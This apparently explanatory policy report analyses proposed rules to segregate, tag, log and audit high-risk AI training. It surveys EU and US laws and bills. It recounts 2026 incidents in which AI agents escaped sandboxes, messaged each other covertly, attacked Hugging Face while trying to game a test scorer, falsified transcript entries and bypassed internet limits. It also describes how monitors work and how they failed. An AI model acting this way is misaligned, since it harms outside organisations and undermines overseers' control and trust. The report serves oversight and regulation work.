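# Mandatory Segregation and Logging of High-Risk AI Training and Deployment

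## What the requirement is and why it is proposed

Mandatory segregation and logging is a proposed kind of rule for companies that develop advanced AI models. It would require developers to keep certain dangerous work separate from their other work, label it, log it and let auditors inspect the logs. Most of this work happens out of public view, in training runs, tests and internal uses of a model, often months before anyone outside the company can use the model. Sometimes the company never intends to release the model at all. Parts of such a rule already appear in separate laws, bills and company policies.

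The rule covers high-risk activities: kinds of training, testing or use that could cause severe harm before any public release. Training a model to break into computer systems is one example. The condition that brings the duty into force, such as an amount of computing or a test result, is the trigger. Once an activity meets the trigger, the developer has four obligations:

- **Separate.** The activity must go through a channel, which is a separate set of machines, accounts and procedures, and may run nowhere else.
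- **Tag.** Each run (one computing job, or a connected series of them) must carry a machine-readable label that states its risk class, its purpose and the person responsible.
- **Log.** The developer must keep a time-ordered record of what ran, who started it, on which machines and with what result.
- **Audit.** Auditors must be able to read the log and compare it with other evidence.

Separation, logs, tags and audits each achieve little alone. Without separation, the log mixes a few dangerous runs with thousands of routine ones, and a reader who can't tell them apart has to open them all. Nobody can check a developer's claim that all its cyber training stays inside the channel unless there is a log. Tags connect the two, because software can refuse to start a run whose tag does not match the machines it requests, and an auditor can pull up every run of one class. If no audit follows, the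 developer faces no consequences for a false tag.

### The stages of a model's life and the machines behind them

A large language model begins with pre-training, in which it spends weeks or months learning to predict text from an enormous body of writing and code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model tries tasks, software scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. In many of these tasks the model is set up as an agent, meaning that it can act by running commands, browsing or writing files. Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, each of which is a working model.

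Evaluation is testing. Developers do much of it with safeguards off, because refusals would hide how well the model can carry out dangerous requests. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Public release, if it happens, comes last. These stages overlap. Staff may be using one checkpoint while RL continues on its successor, and a dangerous ability that appears during RL can exist inside the company long before customers have access to the model.

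All of this runs on computing clusters, which are large groups of machines with processors suited to AI work, joined by a fast network so that thousands of them can share one job. Researchers normally send a request to a job scheduler, which is software that queues requests, assigns machines, starts the jobs and frees the machines afterwards. The request gives an account name, a number of machines and a program to run. A rule-maker who wants tags on every run would therefore start with the scheduler, which records machine time whether or not anybody fills in a form. Those records would show, for example, that 500 processors worked for nine days under a certain account, but not whether the run was training a model to play chess or to break into computer systems.

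### One run from request to audit

Suppose a developer under such a rule wants its agent to get better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A researcher requests an RL run on 512 processors for ten days, starting from a named checkpoint, with a set of practice targets and refusals switched off. Offensive cyber training is on the rule's list, so the trigger applies whatever the size of the run. A reviewer outside her team approves the request and issues a tag that records the class "cyber", the purpose, the researcher's name and the starting checkpoint.

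The general cluster's scheduler rejects any job with that tag, while the channel's scheduler accepts it and starts it on machines that hold no customer data and give the agents no internet access. From then on, software writes the log, and the researcher cannot edit it. The log records the start time, the machines, the code version, the commands the agents issue and every alert.

On the fourth day, a monitor flags an agent for probing the network around its sandbox, the closed virtual computer that confines its actions. OpenAI's practice suggests what should happen next. When such a monitor raises a flag, the company pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as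 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, and estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. In the imaginary case, the staff pause the run, correct a faulty setting and restart. The log records the alert, the names, the times and the reason for restarting.

The run ends with a new checkpoint. Its lineage, the record of which models, data and runs it came from, now includes cyber training, and so will the lineage of every model made from it. Two months later an auditor asks for all runs of the class "cyber" and reads the entries for day four. For the reconciliation, she then adds up the processor-hours of all declared runs, including 512 × 240 = 122,880 for this one, and compares the total with the hours the machines delivered. A gap means that somebody ran something without declaring it. A run with a false tag leaves no gap, because its hours are still declared,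 so she also picks some runs with harmless tags and inspects their records.

### Why attention moved inside the developer

Checks on AI models used to happen mostly around public release. A developer tested a model, wrote up the results and decided whether to sell access, which made sense when the main worry was what customers might do with it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how that worry has shifted. Staff may have access to versions without safeguards, and thieves may steal a model before release. Models also now help to build and monitor their successors. At Anthropic, Claude writes over 80% of the internal code, and a model in that position could skew experiments or hide inconvenient results in ways researchers would find very hard to notice.

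OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and it paused access. In one case, Transformer reports, the model posted its test results on a public site despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. Developers file reports on internal risks with California, but the reports are private and have no minimum standard for their content. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside" what they contain. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, concludes that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

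### The incidents of July to September 2026

An OpenAI evaluation in early July made the subject urgent. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but containment failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Around 95% of the agents were copies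 of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Later, on 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own clusters.

OpenAI had received warnings. Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in May, and late that month an internal team observed both the notes and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run; they advised that the run could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led to repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face detected and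 stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face went public on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on 20 July, twelve days after they had reached the internet and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation. It disclosed its part on 21 July.

Shutting the model down took longer. OpenAI writes that by 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July the company identified and shut down one more checkpoint. A complete lineage record would have listed that checkpoint from the start.

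The evidence available to the investigators bears directly on how a log should be designed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model. The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from an OpenAI search for signs of intrusion, and they received a set chosen by a simple rule only on a later visit. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts were missing small pieces. About 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, which were all small tests as far as the investigators could tell. These falsified entries are one argument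 for transcripts that nobody can alter once written. The investigators still reached firm conclusions about the main events, with OpenAI's cooperation and within seven questions agreed beforehand. OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a malicious software package ran on 15 real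 systems.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three by the next day, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Because the records already existed and the review found the intrusions so quickly, the incidents support the audit part of the rule more than the logging part. They also involved a contractor, so a rule that covered only a developer's own clusters could have missed all three.

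The third case arose in training on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent was working on a search task without permission to access the live internet. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent connected to an outside chatbot, sent a test question and, when that worked, sent 18 more. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. This was far quicker than in July, and this time the developer's own monitoring detected the incident.

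OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing a review of several summer incidents on US government websites, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering and distributing information. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had strengthened its containment, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

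### Whether ordinary security duties would suffice

One can read these incidents as computer security failures, since their causes included flawed software, wrong settings and alerts that staff did not follow up. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view of the July incident, and Anthropic calls its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around a model. If that is right, lawmakers need only impose duties familiar from other industries: restricting access, fixing known flaws, testing defences, acting on alerts and telling victims. The design of OpenAI's July tests also supports this view. They already ran in an environment that the company had isolated from the internet and from its other infrastructure, so an order to segregate them would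 have required what OpenAI believed it was already doing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), however, traces part of the cause of the attack to training. The company found that attempts to probe the infrastructure, and unauthorised messages between agents, had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. An ordinary security log of logins and network traffic is unlikely to show this trend. A log that links transcripts to training runs, and runs to the models they produce, could show it before the next evaluation starts.

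Supporters of records also argue that, without them, outsiders could not have known of these events. That claim is too strong. Hugging Face discovered its intruder before OpenAI did, and Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Outsiders can find an incident once an agent has touched their systems, provided they are watching. But they could not have found the notes of May, the alert of 27 June or the decision to let that run continue, which are public because OpenAI chose to publish them. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA, US law contains no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI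 had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A duty to notify victims would cover some of those cases, but not a run that went wrong entirely inside the developer, because it would have no outside victim.

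## What laws, bills and company policies already require

No law in force requires developers to do all four of these things: route dangerous training or testing through a separate channel, tag the runs, log them, and open the log to auditors. Several laws and bills include one or two of these duties, and some apply to work inside the company before any release. Most require outside audits or reports to government. Separation and tagging rarely appear in binding text, and the one law that requires automatic logs requires them for finished products in use.

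### The European Union

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and must support monitoring after sale. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

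The Act defines "high-risk" differently from the proposed rule. It applies the term to AI that helps make sensitive decisions, such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and border control, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An Article 12 log might show how a hiring tool ranked applicants, but it would contain nothing about the training runs that produced the tool's model. The duties are not yet in force, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

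Article 2 excludes from the Act research, testing and development on an AI system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, although tests in real-world conditions stay covered. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that this exclusion covers, so the Act would not have required the developer to log the evaluation even if Article 12 had been in force.

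The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If such a model is classed as posing systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

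The Code comes closer to the proposed rule than the Act's logging articles do. Signatories commit to assess risks during development, with lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. They also keep documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Code's security measures include sandboxes around models and a register of every device and location that holds the weights. OpenAI could have used such a register in July to find the checkpoint that its staff had overlooked.

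However, the Code's documentation describes models and contains little about individual runs. An official can read in the file which evaluations the developer carried out and their results, but can't detect an evaluation the developer left out, because the file doesn't show how the developer used its machine time.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by training compute, and places heavier duties on developers with large revenues. These larger developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

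Developers must submit these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

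SB 53 therefore applies to work before release, unlike the EU's logging articles. But the state receives very little raw evidence. The developer decides how to assess its internal use and how to summarise the assessment, and SB 53 does not require it to keep a record of the runs behind either document or to get an outside audit.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the general approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This produces facts that later laws can draw on, without fixing rules too early. The paper adds that California will need better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Public checking of work inside the developer is still weak, because officials have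 no run log to inspect or auditor's report to read.

The definition of an incident leaves another gap. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, writes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The likely reason in California is that loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and copying another company's private code does not injure anyone. IFP's reading is debatable, because SB 53 also counts cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, which might cover the transcript entries that the agents falsified.

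New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Amendments agreed with the governor based the act on California's text, which requires developers to keep only unredacted copies of what they publish, for five years. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

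Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and adds annual independent audits from 2028, but auditors will still depend on the records the developer chose to make.

### How a company's own policy can become binding

Some companies already follow parts of the proposed rule voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, monitors RL training and tool-using evaluations on its most capable models. In California, some commitments of this kind are legally binding, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a large developer committed in its framework to running all cyber training in a separate, logged channel, the state could seek a penalty if it ran any elsewhere.

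The promise has to be in the framework, though, and a blog post announcing a practice doesn't count. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that developers "can revise their own safety commitments at will". Penalties for broken promises also give cautious companies a reason to promise less, because a company that commits to detailed separation takes on a risk that a rival with a vague framework avoids. California's method is therefore unlikely to produce a common standard for channels or logs.

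### The federal reporting duty that lapsed

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that applied to training itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, covering training runs under way or planned for the next six months.

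President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized its proposed rule. The rule would have given officials advance notice of large runs and a description of the security around them, but no record of what happened during a run. Because its main trigger was size, a small run with a dangerous purpose could have gone unreported.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July with four co-sponsors. Its duties grow with the developer's size, and many apply inside the company.

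A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. Roughly every three months, it would send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. Once a year, a third party with no financial interest in the company and with access to its records, staff and systems would audit whether it had followed its framework. The very largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the company had kept its commitments and whether its safeguards were good enough, and would report at least every six months.

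The bill covers more incidents than California's law. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, even if nobody is hurt, and the developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The July attack would very probably have qualified if OpenAI's research model was large enough to fall under the bill.

The deadline might have changed little, because the long delay came before OpenAI connected the attack with its agents, and it disclosed the attack a day after that. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer understands an incident cannot make the developer understand it sooner, which is what logs are meant to help with.

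The bill contains no general duty to separate dangerous work, but its emergency powers could impose some separation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order may apply to particular purposes or "means or channels of access", and may depend on whether specified security measures are in place. The Secretary could therefore forbid a developer to train a certain model on offensive cyber tasks except on isolated machines. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The power would therefore not establish a permanent separate channel for dangerous work.

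An emergency order would also cover any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including through further RL, unless the order says otherwise. To comply, a developer would need to know which checkpoints descend from the named model. Compliance would therefore depend on lineage records, which the bill does not expressly require developers to keep.

The bill's explicit retention duties cover other documents. Developers would keep audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and assessment reports with their supporting materials for at least five years. They would also keep whatever they redact from public reports. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made while the work is going on. Judging by the bill's text, the objection is sound,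 because auditors can access only records that exist. If nobody recorded which commands the agents issued in June, an auditor with broad access in December could not recover them.

Regulators could fill part of this gap. Within 180 days after the bill becomes law, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must already cover cybersecurity, incident response and internal governance. A rule on run logs could plausibly fit under those topics, but a developer could equally argue that Congress listed the topics and left logs out.

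The bill would require developers to publish redacted audit and assessment reports within 30 days of receiving them, whether or not they were releasing a model. But they would have to publish the report on a particular model only when they deployed it. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore send a model to an outside testing company, as Anthropic did with Irregular, without publishing a report on that model.

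### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill's contents could join a larger package ready for a vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January.

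*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add federal disclosure and audit duties that explicitly cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

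The July text bars states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Under the rewrite that Politico described, federal law would displace only less stringent state laws, which would leave states far more room to require separate channels and run logs. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

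The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, is narrower. The Commerce Department would designate the models that pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable events include attempts to evade human oversight, theft of weights and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful systems, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. IFP notes that the duty would apply to models a company uses only internally. Moran's description of the bill mentions no duty to keep logs, so a developer with poor monitoring would discover, and therefore report, fewer incidents.

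The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced in August, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work goes ahead without human review. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that federal testing would be voluntary, so a company could avoid the questions by declining to take part.

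WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two more House proposals relevant to the rule. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems. Doing either reliably would be hard without a list of the machines and checkpoints in use. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines on how to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. An inspector could use an agent's identifier, like a tag, to find out whose agent it is, but a tag on a run must also include the run's purpose and risk class.

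In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had announced a revived AI safety bill by mid-September but had not yet introduced it, according to WLRN. Thune was majority leader at the time, but his party loses control of the Senate in January. Bernie Sanders had announced a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, to be introduced with Greg Casar in the House. A ban would remove the need for a channel for the forbidden work, but it would leave open how anyone checks that the work has stopped.

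Anthropic has shared its own bill with members of Congress, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, which would be slower than issuing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. Like the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the bill would override some state laws.

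### Proposals that come closer to the full rule

ARI's blueprint has the strongest record-keeping duty of the proposals for federal law. ARI is concerned that automated AI research could advance too fast for any fixed cycle of standards and inspections. Companies hold the evidence of whether this is happening and have reasons to keep it private, so ARI concludes that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform.

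ARI's proposal borrows from financial regulation, under which US listed companies file a report every quarter and a separate notice when something important happens in between. AI developers would do the same for the automation of their research, with four business days to report a material change. The filings would be confidential. They would mainly contain figures that an outsider can check, above all the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity. Developers would also report what share of the AI systems' output a human examined, and whether people could intervene before it was used in further research. A company's own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaced, could only supplement these figures.

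Developers would have to keep internal records supporting the filings or face penalties. The regulator could examine those records itself or send an accredited private verifier. ARI would also bar penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, or for an error that the developer found and corrected in good faith.

ARI does not call for developers to separate or tag anything, but its central figure would be hard to produce without tags. Suppose a cluster delivers 10 million processor-hours in a quarter, and agents use 4 million of them on experiments they planned and started themselves. The autonomous share is 40%, but calculating it requires sorting every job into autonomous or supervised work. If people label each job when it starts, an examiner can check the labels against the scheduler's records. If staff sort the jobs from memory at the end of the quarter, the result is an estimate, which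 under ARI should play only a supporting role.

The special filings cover only automated AI research, so the cyber run described earlier would instead come under the blueprint's general safety standards. Those standards would apply to internal use as well as release, and government examiners would test models and inspect practices against them from the outset. A regulator could in principle add a separation requirement to the standards. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on an ARI framework that also aims to give Washington a closer view of AI's role in building new models.

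IFP wants developers to publish much of the same information but advises against requiring it by law. Its 23 recommendations include many figures for developers to publish, such as how they divide compute between training, other research and commercial use, how AI-designed and human-designed experiments compare in compute use, and how often humans review each type of task. IFP thinks mandates for public disclosure should focus on risk management: safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

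IFP gives little direct argument for drawing the line there, but its general tests for policy suggest its reasons. A measure should have few downsides if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared, should not disadvantage cautious companies, and should not create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse. IFP also accepts that details of some breakthroughs may be too important to the US lead over other countries to publish.

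IFP and ARI disagree less than it first appears, since IFP objects to compulsory publication and ARI proposes confidential filings. Few of IFP's objections apply to a report that only a federal office can read, although its concern about a new regulatory apparatus still does. The remaining question is whether companies will volunteer the figures. IFP hopes that employees and industry bodies will press for openness, and points out that OpenAI and Google published far more about their models between 2020 and 2022. But its own survey of current practice found that developers disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. Voluntary figures in different formats would not be enough for a rule that depends on comparing companies or adding up compute.

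Neither blueprint would make separation compulsory. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a paper on isolating dangerous models, argues that the law should require models with systemic risk to run on an isolating layer between the model and the machines it uses. Such a law would need to specify how strong the layer must be, because OpenAI's July tests would have nominally met a requirement simply to isolate the model.

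The UK government's AI Security Institute, by contrast, does not seek to mandate requirements. The institute, which tests advanced models, published a statement on development practices in October 2026. The statement may influence careful developers, but they can ignore it without breaking any rule.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Separation | Tags | Logs | Audit | Work before release |
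|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | No | No | Automatic logs of use, kept at least six months | Authorities can request logs | No, except real-world tests |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Partly: sandboxes among its security measures | No, but a register of where weights are | Model documentation for ten years; no run log | AI Office can request documents | Yes, for models intended for the market |
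| California SB 53 (in force) | No | No | No | No | Yes: summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | No | No | Yes: framework covers internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No | Annual, from 2028 | Similar to California |
| Executive Order 14110 and 2024 proposal (lapsed) | No | No | No; periodic reports | No | Yes: large training runs |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (in committee) | Only through an emergency order | No | No run log; audit files kept | Annual; ongoing for the largest developers | Yes |
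| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | No | No | No; incident reports | No | Yes |
| ARI blueprint | No | Not stated, but compute shares need job labels | Internal records of automated research | Government examiners, later also private verifiers | Yes |
| IFP recommendations | No | No | No; voluntary figures | No | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute statement | Not mandatory | Not mandatory | Not mandatory | Not mandatory | No binding duty |

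## Deciding which activities and thresholds trigger the duty

Most existing laws and bills on advanced AI apply once a model or a developer passes a certain size. A rule on separate channels and logs must also distinguish between jobs, because most of those on a large developer's machines are routine. Its drafters must list the activities that count as high-risk and then set thresholds low enough that the duty begins before a dangerous run can finish, but high enough to keep ordinary work from filling the channel.

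### Which activities to list

Very large pre-training runs are the easiest to identify because a developer starts few of them, plans them well ahead and can estimate their size in advance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of pre-training as a stand-in for risk, but they expect that rules may later have to focus on post-training (later training stages such as RL) or inference (running a trained model).

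During pre-training, a model issues no commands and contacts no other computers, and the incidents of July and September happened in evaluations and reinforcement learning. The main danger at this stage is theft of the weights, which calls for strong security whether or not a rule requires a channel. Pre-training is still worth logging because it is the first entry in the lineage of every later model. The start of a large run is also a natural point for a review. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run from November to January to improve its safeguards first.

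The case for sending RL on tool-using agents through the channel is stronger. The agents act on real machines, and their training may reward them for probing the network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that before July the company concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal use of its best models, because these combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. In September's incident, the agent reached the internet through a wrong setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the expanded monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes.

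This kind of RL may be too broad a category to list, since developers also use it to teach agents to fix spreadsheets or write routine code. A rule could exempt experiments on weak models by setting a minimum capability, as OpenAI does for its monitoring.

Tests with safeguards switched off should also trigger the duty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a simulated version of ExploitGym's hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, instead of solving the task. Astra, a newer model, never did. OpenAI also replayed the records of July's ExploitGym evaluation through its new monitoring system, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own product on an incident it already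 understood, so the result probably overstates how well the monitoring works.

A safety rule should encourage testing, but every extra approval makes a test slower. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes letting developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society from their compute totals, so that they have no reason to skip it. A rule can adopt that exemption and still require the tests to run in the segregated, logged channel. Testing a model for biological weapons knowledge does not make it more capable, but the test may use a copy that no longer refuses requests, and that copy is dangerous for as long as it runs. A standing approval for routine tests inside the channel would remove most of the delay.

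Training on hazardous biological or cyber data can be dangerous at a very small scale, because a short run on well-chosen material may add a harmful ability to an already capable model. OpenAI applies its strictest security to all cyber-related work, as well as to Astra. Hazardous data is hard to define because ordinary pre-training text includes biology papers and a great deal of code, and people who defend software need many of the same skills as attackers. The rule should therefore cover data collected or generated to improve a model's ability to design weapons or exploit software, but not data that merely mentions these subjects.

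To decide how severe the potential harm must be, a rule-maker could borrow from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

Automated AI research is harder to list because it comes in degrees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and AI can do some or all of these. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026, on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI collaborated with people or led the work in more than 90% of the company's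 AI research and development. It led 26% under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

A rule that covered collaboration would push nearly all of Anthropic's research into the channel, which would then separate very little, while one limited to full autonomy would have applied to nothing in August. The middle category was about a quarter of the work and growing fast. Moving it to separate machines may do little good, because the worry is more about many small decisions that nobody reviews than about one dangerous experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers could produce more code and experiments than people can check, and that staff may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Logs address this more directly than isolation does. A sensible rule would require tags and logs once agents lead the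 work, and reserve the channel for research in which agents choose and run experiments without approval.

Internal deployment of very capable models raises a similar problem. The case for listing it grew stronger in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the speed-up came from unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A rule triggered only by release would not have covered any of them.

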